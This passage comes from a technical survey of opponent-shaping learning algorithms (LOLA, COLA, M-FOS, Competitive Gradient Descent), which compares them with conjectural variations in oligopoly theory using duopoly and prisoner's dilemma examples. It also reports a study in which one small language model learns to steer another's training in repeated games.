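The chain rule turns the first consistency equation into

u₁ = α · [∂π₁/∂x + (∂u₂/∂x) · ∂π₁/∂y],

where the derivatives of π₁ are taken at player 2's expected next action, y + u₂. When play comes to rest, both steps are zero, so player 2's expected action equals its present one and

∂π₁/∂x + (∂u₂/∂x) · ∂π₁/∂y = 0.

This is the first-order condition for a CVE. The conjectural variation r₁ is ∂u₂/∂x, the change in the opponent's next step per unit change in the player's own action. Here r₁ is the slope of the step the opponent will actually take, whereas the gradient conjecture of Chasnov and colleagues uses the slope of a plain gradient step.

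The condition matches the one for a Nash equilibrium only if the second term is zero. This happens if the opponent's next step does not depend on the player's action, or if a small change in the opponent's action would not affect the player's payoff. Modelling the opponent correctly does not make either true. Learners usually respond to each other, so a correct conjecture usually has a nonzero slope.

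In the duopoly, the equations have one linear solution for each look-ahead rate, apart from the rate of about 0.707 at which the formula below divides by zero. The slope is

r = −α(1 − 2α)/(1 − 2α²).

At α = 0.1, the slope r is −0.082. Each firm produces 1/(3 + r), or 0.343, and earns 0.1078 instead of the Cournot profit of 0.1111. The slope is smaller in size than α because firm 2 expects firm 1 to correct itself. If firm 1's output is one unit too high, firm 1 will remove 0.184 of a unit in its next step. Firm 2 therefore reacts only to the remaining 0.816 and cuts its own output by a tenth of that, or 0.082.

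| Look-ahead rate | Slope assumed by LOLA | Output under full LOLA | Consistent slope | Output under consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.346 | −0.082 | 0.343 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.389 | −0.146 | 0.350 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.333 |

The last row is a special case in which consistency restores the Nash outcome. At α = 0.5, the consistent rule moves each firm straight to 1/3 from any starting point. Neither firm's next step then depends on the other's current output, so the correct conjecture is zero. At slightly higher values of α, each firm overshoots when it corrects its output, and the slope becomes positive. At α = 0.55, the slope is +0.14 and the firms settle at 0.319, below the Cournot level.

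### Why Bresnahan's condition gives a different answer

Bresnahan's condition also requires each conjecture to have the right slope, but in this duopoly it gives a slope of −1 and a price of zero. When each firm's reaction becomes the other's next conjecture, as in the updates that Calderone and colleagues studied, the slopes go from zero to −1/2, −2/3 and −3/4, approaching −1. Higher-order LOLA looks similar, but with α = 0.1 the corresponding slopes are −0.1, −0.08 and −0.082.

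Bresnahan's condition and the consistency equations define a response differently. The first uses the slope of a reaction function, which describes firm 2's complete adjustment to an output that firm 1 keeps fixed. The second uses one step of firm 2's learning, taken while firm 1 is also expected to move. If firm 1 kept its output one unit higher, and firm 2 used the consistent rule with α = 0.1, firm 2 would have cut its own output by 0.082 after one step, 0.148 after two and 0.203 after three. The total cut would approach 0.444. The conjecture of −0.082 is correct only for the first step, and no single number describes the whole adjustment.

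Increasing the look-ahead rate does not close the gap. The consistent slope never falls below −0.146 in the range where higher orders converge, because firms that take larger steps also correct their own outputs faster.

In the Tandem game, no equilibrium satisfies Bresnahan's condition. Each rider's first-order condition fixes the total force, so each reaction function has a slope of −1. A rider who conjectured this slope would believe that the other cancels every push and would pedal ever harder. The consistency equations, however, have a solution with a finite resting point. At α = 0.1, this solution corresponds to a slope of −0.146.

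### COLA in other games

Willi and colleagues found clearer benefits in the Hamiltonian game, the previous section's zero-sum game with costs xy and −xy. They prove that LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) move away from the equilibrium at (0, 0) at any look-ahead rate above 1. The linear consistent rule converges at every rate, and each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by

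(1 + α²)/(1 + 2α²)².

At α = 1, the consistent rule multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 2/9 at every step, whereas full LOLA doubles it. The consistent rule preserves this equilibrium because player 1's cost does not change with y when x is zero, and player 2's cost does not change with x when y is zero. The slope of the conjecture therefore does not affect where play comes to rest.

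In the Ultimatum game, player 1 offers to split $10 either equally or with $8 for itself and $2 for player 2. Player 2 always accepts the equal split and learns how often to accept the unequal one. Since $2 is better than nothing, player 2's ordinary gradient favours acceptance. But player 1 does better with the equal split only if player 2 accepts the unequal one less than 5/8 of the time. To get the equal split, player 2 therefore has to account for how its refusals affect player 1's learning. At low look-ahead rates, every method Willi and colleagues tried ended with the unequal split. At a high rate, only COLA reached the equal split consistently.

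The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a weaker test, because the networks did not solve the equations well.

| Look-ahead rate | Loss of LOLA | Loss at order 4 | Loss of COLA | Outcome with COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.00000009 | 0.16 | Mutual defection |
| 1.0 | not legible | 381 | 1.06 | Near-optimal total payoff |

At the lower rate, COLA was less consistent than ordinary LOLA, even though it was designed for consistency. At the higher rate, COLA's players learned a noisy version of tit-for-tat. Their rules satisfied the consistency equations only roughly, so this result does not establish that learners cooperate when they model each other correctly.

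### The correction about Competitive Gradient Descent

A simple formula once seemed to make COLA's networks unnecessary. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, proposed a rule in which the players' steps form the Nash equilibrium of a small approximate game. With costs C₁ and C₂, player 1 chooses its step Δx to minimise

Δx · ∂C₁/∂x + Δx · Δy · ∂²C₁/∂x∂y + Δx²/(2α),

and player 2 does the same for Δy. The last term discourages large steps, for which the approximation would be poor. Solving for both steps at once requires inverting a matrix, and the inverse can be written as a series. The first term of the series is gradient play. Adding the second gives the best step against a gradient player, adding the third gives the best step against that player, and so on.

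Schäfer and Anandkumar stated that this series "would recover high order LOLA", which would have made their rule an exact formula for the limit of higher-order LOLA. Willi and colleagues prove that the series instead recovers higher-order LookAhead. In the approximate game, each player takes the other's step as given, so the influence term never appears.

Suppose both firms in the duopoly produce 0.25 and α is 0.1. A gradient player would expand by 0.025. The best step against 0.025 is 0.0225, the best step against 0.0225 is 0.02275, and the series approaches 0.02273. Each firm then forecasts the other's step correctly but conjectures a slope of zero, so the firms settle at the Cournot outcome for any α. Competitive Gradient Descent therefore predicts the level of the opponent's next action correctly but ignores its slope, while COLA is designed to get both right. In the repeated prisoner's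 dilemma, Competitive Gradient Descent ends in mutual defection even at a high look-ahead rate.

Competitive Gradient Descent does not satisfy the consistency equations in the zero-sum Hamiltonian game, although Willi and colleagues also remark that it resolves the inconsistency in zero-sum games. In their own solution of the game, player 1's consistent step is −α(y + 2αx)/(1 + 2α²), whereas Competitive Gradient Descent gives −α(y + αx)/(1 + α²). Both steps are zero at the same equilibrium.

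### Later approaches to mutual prediction

Willi and colleagues left open whether the consistency equations have solutions in general games, and how to extend COLA to more than two players or to large neural-network policies. Much of the later work avoids the equations. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, for example, makes no assumption about the opponent's rule that could be inconsistent. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) points out that, as a result, the method has to train over many complete learning runs in sequence. Its own method instead gives each learner an extra reward for reciprocating, so that ordinary first-order learning is enough.

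Other experiments make the shaper's model correct by choosing a simple opponent. In one set of tests in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, one language model shapes another, which treats the shaper as part of a fixed environment. The shaper updates only at the end of a trial, after its opponent has updated several times. This setup measures how well one learner can influence another, but the question of consistency arises only when both learners try to influence each other.

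Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) return to that question in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They observe that learning-aware algorithms often implicitly assume that other agents are not learning-aware, and they make consistent mutual prediction their central problem. Their agents hold beliefs about the whole world, including themselves, and predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. If an agent's hypotheses include the true description of this world, its predictions converge to the truth. They construct idealised agents that meet this condition by starting with a prior over all computable worlds. These agents serve as a theoretical standard, but no one could run them in full.

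The agents can also cooperate for a reason absent from COLA. An agent that knows it resembles its opponent can treat its own choice as evidence about the opponent's. Two identical copies in a single-round prisoner's dilemma can then both cooperate, because each expects the other to choose as it does. In the duopoly, a firm that reasoned this way about an identical rival would calculate as if its conjectural variation were +1, and would choose the joint-monopoly output. Its expectation would be correct even though the rival would not be responding to it, because firms that reason alike would choose the same output.

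## Did opponent-aware learning grow out of conjectural variations?

LOLA's influence term contains a conjectural variation, and COLA, like Bresnahan's theory, requires players to be right about each other's responses. This overlap could be a case of descent, in which the algorithms' developers took the idea from economics; independent rediscovery, in which they arrived at it without knowing the economic work; or unification, in which later researchers fitted both into one framework.

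Reference lists are the best available evidence of influence. They include only sources the authors acknowledge, so they cannot rule out an uncited influence, such as a lecture an author partly remembers. But if several papers by different authors all omit a literature, the simplest explanation is that their authors were not using it.

### What the authors cited

LookAhead was the first of the algorithms described in earlier sections. Zhang and Lesser cite eight works on multi-agent learning and one textbook on dynamical systems. They started from a 2000 analysis of gradient play by Satinder Singh, Michael Kearns and Yishay Mansour, and added the forecast of the opponent's next strategy. Their closest link to the economics of conjectures is a 2003 paper by Junling Hu and Michael Wellman, who had studied conjectural equilibrium in 1998. But the 2003 paper is about learning Nash equilibria,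 and a conjectural equilibrium does not require any belief about how rivals respond.

None of the LOLA paper's 47 references is about conjectural variations. Foerster and colleagues cite game theory textbooks for standard definitions and results, and Robert Axelrod's work for tit-for-tat. They name two closely related methods. One is Zhang and Lesser's forecast, which they distinguish from LOLA because it is not meant to influence the opponent. The other is a 2016 method by Luke Metz and colleagues for training generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. Metz's method differentiates through several of the opposing network's updates.

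A method for shaping other agents' learning in multi-agent reinforcement learning existed before LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues describe as the first, to their knowledge. In *Learning from induced changes in opponent (re)actions in multi-agent games*, 't Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré (2005) argued that existing algorithms ignored the effect of an agent's actions on its opponents' future policies. The LOLA paper does not cite their work, and they cite no work on conjectural variations.

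Their algorithm, StrOPM, estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round, and assumes that recent trends will continue. For example, if the probability of cooperation after mutual cooperation has risen from 0.50 to 0.60 over ten rounds, the forecast for the next round is 0.61. An agent's own action helps determine which outcome occurs, and therefore which forecast applies. StrOPM adjusts its policy towards the action with the highest expected total payoff over the next four rounds.

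't Hoen and colleagues had two StrOPM agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.35 for mutual cooperation and 0.10 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0.50 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The agents learned to cooperate and to punish defection. Without the forecast of changes in the opponent's policy, they learned to defect. This comparison shows that the cooperation depended on the assumed response, as the outcome of a CVE depends on the players' conjectures.

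Another problem with StrOPM is that it attributes a trend in the opponent's policy to its own actions, even if the opponent would have changed anyway. Jean-Marie and Tidball's learning rule for economic players, published a year later, has a similar flaw because it attributes all of one firm's change in behaviour to another firm.

Letcher and colleagues built Stable Opponent Shaping from LOLA and Zhang and Lesser's method, which they named LookAhead. They cite a 1965 paper in the economics journal *Econometrica*, but it concerns the existence and uniqueness of equilibria in concave games, not conjectures.

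COLA's main reference list also contains no work on conjectural variations, although its central requirement closely resembles the one economists had debated since the 1930s. Willi and colleagues trace the inconsistency problem to Letcher's 2018 thesis and the Stable Opponent Shaping paper.

### The connection made in 2019

Chasnov and colleagues had already connected the two literatures by then, in a 2019 workshop paper, two years after LOLA first appeared. They cite Bresnahan, Figuières, Friedman and Mezzetti, and Lindh alongside LookAhead, LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping. They were looking for a common way to design learning rules and for faster convergence.

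They say that one can derive the core of several existing algorithms from conjectures. This claim is mathematical, and they do not suggest that the algorithms' inventors derived them that way. Their table describes only one use of LOLA, in which one player has a gradient conjecture and the other uses plain gradient play. When two LOLA players meet, as in the best-known experiments, both have gradient conjectures.

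Calderone and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2019 paper, describe the history the same way. They present opponent modelling in machine learning and conjectural variations in game theory as work from different fields, and the 2019 paper as work at the intersection of the two.

Some recent algorithms do come from the economic theory. Morri and colleagues took the idea of consistency for their Stackelberg games directly from conjectural variations, and built COSTAL to learn the conjectures. In their later paper on designing conjectures, they still list linking their framework to multi-agent learning algorithms as future work.

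| Algorithm | Main sources its authors acknowledge | Relation to conjectural variations |
|---|---|---|
| StrOPM (2005) | Opponent modelling and reinforcement learning | Independent rediscovery |
| LookAhead (2010) | Gradient play | Independent, and assumes no response to one's own action |
| LOLA (2017) | Gradient play, with policy prediction as a close relative | Independent rediscovery, unified in 2019 |
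| Stable Opponent Shaping (2018) | LOLA and LookAhead | Inherited from LOLA, unified in 2019 |
| COLA (2022) | LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping | Independent rediscovery of a consistency requirement |
| COSTAL (2025) | Conjectural variations and Stackelberg games | Descent |

### Different assumptions about the response

In both frameworks, a player substitutes the response it expects into its own payoff and then optimises. The two frameworks differ in what responds, how long the response lasts, and how the player knows what response to expect.

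| | Conjectural variations in oligopoly | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| What a player chooses | A price or quantity | The parameters of a policy |
| Expected response | The rival's change in price or quantity, usually a complete reaction | One gradient step in the opponent's parameters |
| Source of the expectation | The player's belief | A calculation from the opponent's payoff |
| Information needed | Own payoff and a conjectured slope | Both payoffs, the opponent's parameters and a look-ahead rate |

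Because LOLA works with parameters, its conjecture depends on how the opponent represents its action. Suppose each firm in the zero-cost duopoly learns a number θ and produces 2θ. A gradient step in θ then changes output four times as much as a step taken directly in output at the same rate, because profit is twice as sensitive to θ and each unit of θ adds two units of output. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the conjectured slope in output becomes −0.4 instead of −0.1, and two firms using the original LOLA rule would settle at outputs of 0.385 each instead of 0.345. The Cournot output and Bresnahan's consistent conjecture would not change, since neither depends on how a firm represents its action.

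A policy can also include responses to the opponent's moves. Tit-for-tat punishes a defection in the next round without any learning, and a LOLA player's payoff function already includes that punishment. The LOLA player's conjecture is about a slower response: how the opponent's policy changes from one repeated game to the next. When economists use a conjecture as shorthand for repeated play, they combine both kinds of response in one number.

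An economist using conjectural variations can explain almost any pair of outputs by choosing suitable conjectures, but a LOLA player must derive its conjecture from the opponent's payoff. In the duopoly, where each firm learns its output directly, the slope is −α, so the original rule can never support the joint monopoly outcome, which needs a slope of +1. Freely chosen conjectures could explain two identical firms that both settled below the Cournot output, but that result would contradict LOLA.

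This precision requires information about the opponent. Willi and colleagues state that COLA assumes access to the opponent's payoff function, parameters and gradients. Foerster and colleagues relaxed one of these assumptions by fitting a model of the opponent's policy to its observed behaviour. The fitted model replaces the opponent's parameters, but calculating the next step still uses the opponent's rewards. Fitting also cannot recover the true parameters of a neural network, because rearranging the units in a layer changes the parameters without changing the behaviour.

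LOLA can earn high returns even when the response it assumes from its opponents is inaccurate. Foerster and colleagues entered it in a tournament against four other kinds of learner, including Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. These opponents do not take the plain gradient steps that LOLA predicts. LOLA still had the highest average return in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it finished near the middle in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

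In a practical version of Zhang and Lesser's algorithm, a player needs no information about its opponent and observes only its own rewards. This version replaces the prediction term with a correction that grows with the probability of the action being adjusted and with the size of the estimated gradient. In a simulation of 100 agents passing tasks to one another, the average task took 24.9 time units, compared with 30.3 and 34.3 for two rival algorithms. The correction steadies learning but does not predict other players' actions, so nothing in it corresponds to a conjecture.

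### Learning to influence without a conjecture

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, keep LOLA's aim but drop its formula for the opponent's next step. Their method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a larger game, the meta-game. Each move in the meta-game is a complete episode of the original game:

1. Both players play an episode with their current policies.
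2. The opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule.
3. The shaper's meta-policy chooses the shaper's policy for the next episode, based on the policies just played or on a record of past play.
4. After many episodes, a general-purpose method such as reinforcement learning adjusts the meta-policy to increase the shaper's total reward. The players then start again.

In the small matrix games, each sequence had 100 learning steps. The shaper never estimates how the opponent will respond. If a choice in the third episode makes the opponent more cooperative in the thirtieth, the benefit counts toward the total reward, and training makes similar choices more likely.

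If firm 2 in the duopoly uses gradient play, firm 1 could use such a method to learn firm 2's full long-run response. LOLA accounts for only the first step of that response. If firm 1 maximised its total profit over a long sequence, it would spend most of the sequence near the Stackelberg leader's output of 0.5 and earn about 0.125 per period, compared with 0.115 for LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 0.1.

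In the final period the firm would have no later response to influence, so it would cut its output to about 0.375, its best response to firm 2. Its behaviour would correspond to a conjecture of −1/2 for most of the sequence and zero at the end, so no constant conjecture would reproduce the whole sequence. An observer could calculate these slopes from the outputs, but this would not show that the firm had formed a conjecture, because the same calculation gives a slope for almost any outcome.

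The experiments with people and machines included both approaches. The machine that estimated the slope of a person's response learned with an explicit conjecture. The machine that adjusted its rule by trial and error used model-free shaping with a single parameter, and the researchers who studied it worked with conjectural variations.

### Exploitation and reciprocity

Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS exploits gradient learners almost optimally and also exploits LOLA. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma against gradient learners, M-FOS learned extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner makes cooperation worthwhile for the opponent but takes a disproportionate share of the gain.

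In the LOLA experiments, mutual defection gives each player −2 per round. With those payoffs, an extortioner might defect in two rounds out of seven against an opponent that always cooperates. The opponent would then average −1.57 and the extortioner −0.71. Both would do better than under mutual defection, but the extortioner would gain three times as much. A learner that follows only its own payoff will still move towards cooperation.

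Two M-FOS agents trained together reached mutually beneficial outcomes instead, and scored higher than two LOLA agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise states that training against naive learners commonly leads to exploitation, while training two shapers against each other leads to reciprocity.

In joint training, each M-FOS agent at first faced only a gradient learner, and Lu and colleagues gradually increased the chance that it would face another M-FOS agent. Without this schedule, the result would depend heavily on the agents' starting policies. The method avoids LOLA's endless chain of models of models, but its training still starts by assuming, as LOLA does, that the opponent is a gradient learner.

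A "model-free" shaper can still have information about its opponent. In the small matrix games, the meta-policy saw both players' complete policies from the previous step. The shaper needed less information than LOLA does, because it did not know the opponent's payoff or learning rule. But a firm rarely sees a competitor's whole strategy. For larger games, Lu and colleagues used past play as the input instead.

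### Shaping between language models

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes its method, Shaper, as a simplified case of M-FOS. One recurrent neural network both plays the game and shapes the opponent's learning. Its inputs describe the current episode, and its internal memory carries information between episodes about how the opponent is learning.

Marta Emili Garcia Segura, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi adapted this idea to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, which they present as the first study of its kind. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, an open model with about two billion parameters. In each round, each model produced a single token as its action. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train small add-on sets of weights, and ran the experiments with five random seeds.

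A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The opponent saw the result of the previous round and updated its weights after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of each outcome in the trial. It updated its weights only after all five episodes, to increase its total reward. In the baseline, both players were ordinary learners that updated after every episode.

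Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with an average payoff of 1. When one player was a shaper, its opponent moved towards outcomes that the shaper could exploit, in this game as well as in matching pennies and chicken. Shaping improved the players' joint result in a more cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma and in a stag hunt, where two players do best if they coordinate on the riskier choice.

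This is good evidence that one small language model can learn to steer another's training, but weaker evidence that the shaper anticipates particular responses. The shaper differs from the baseline player in its inputs, objective and update frequency, and any of these could help. The experiments with people showed that relative speed alone can move play from a Nash to a Stackelberg equilibrium.

The running count also gives the shaper only limited information about the opponent's learning. An opponent that defected for 60 rounds and then cooperated for 20 would have the same count as one that cooperated in a random quarter of the 80 rounds. The shaper cannot use the count to calculate how a change in its own play altered the opponent's, so any expectation about the opponent's learning must lie mostly in the shaper's trained weights.

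Pairing the trained shaper with an opponent that no longer learns, or that learns at a different speed, could test for such an expectation. If the shaper kept playing the same way, it would have learned a strategy that happens to work against one kind of learner. If it gave up short-term rewards only when the opponent could still respond, its behaviour would be closer to acting on a conjecture. It is also unclear whether the result extends to larger models that reason in text before acting, or to opponents that adapt from the conversation without changing their weights.

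Other recent methods treat the opponent's response differently. COSTAL has an explicit conjecture, which is easy to inspect and replace. Advantage Alignment, which a 2026 study applied to investment policy, has no explicit conjecture. The agents in the 2025 work on universal predictive intelligence predict one another, but identical agents can cooperate even if neither can cause the other to change.
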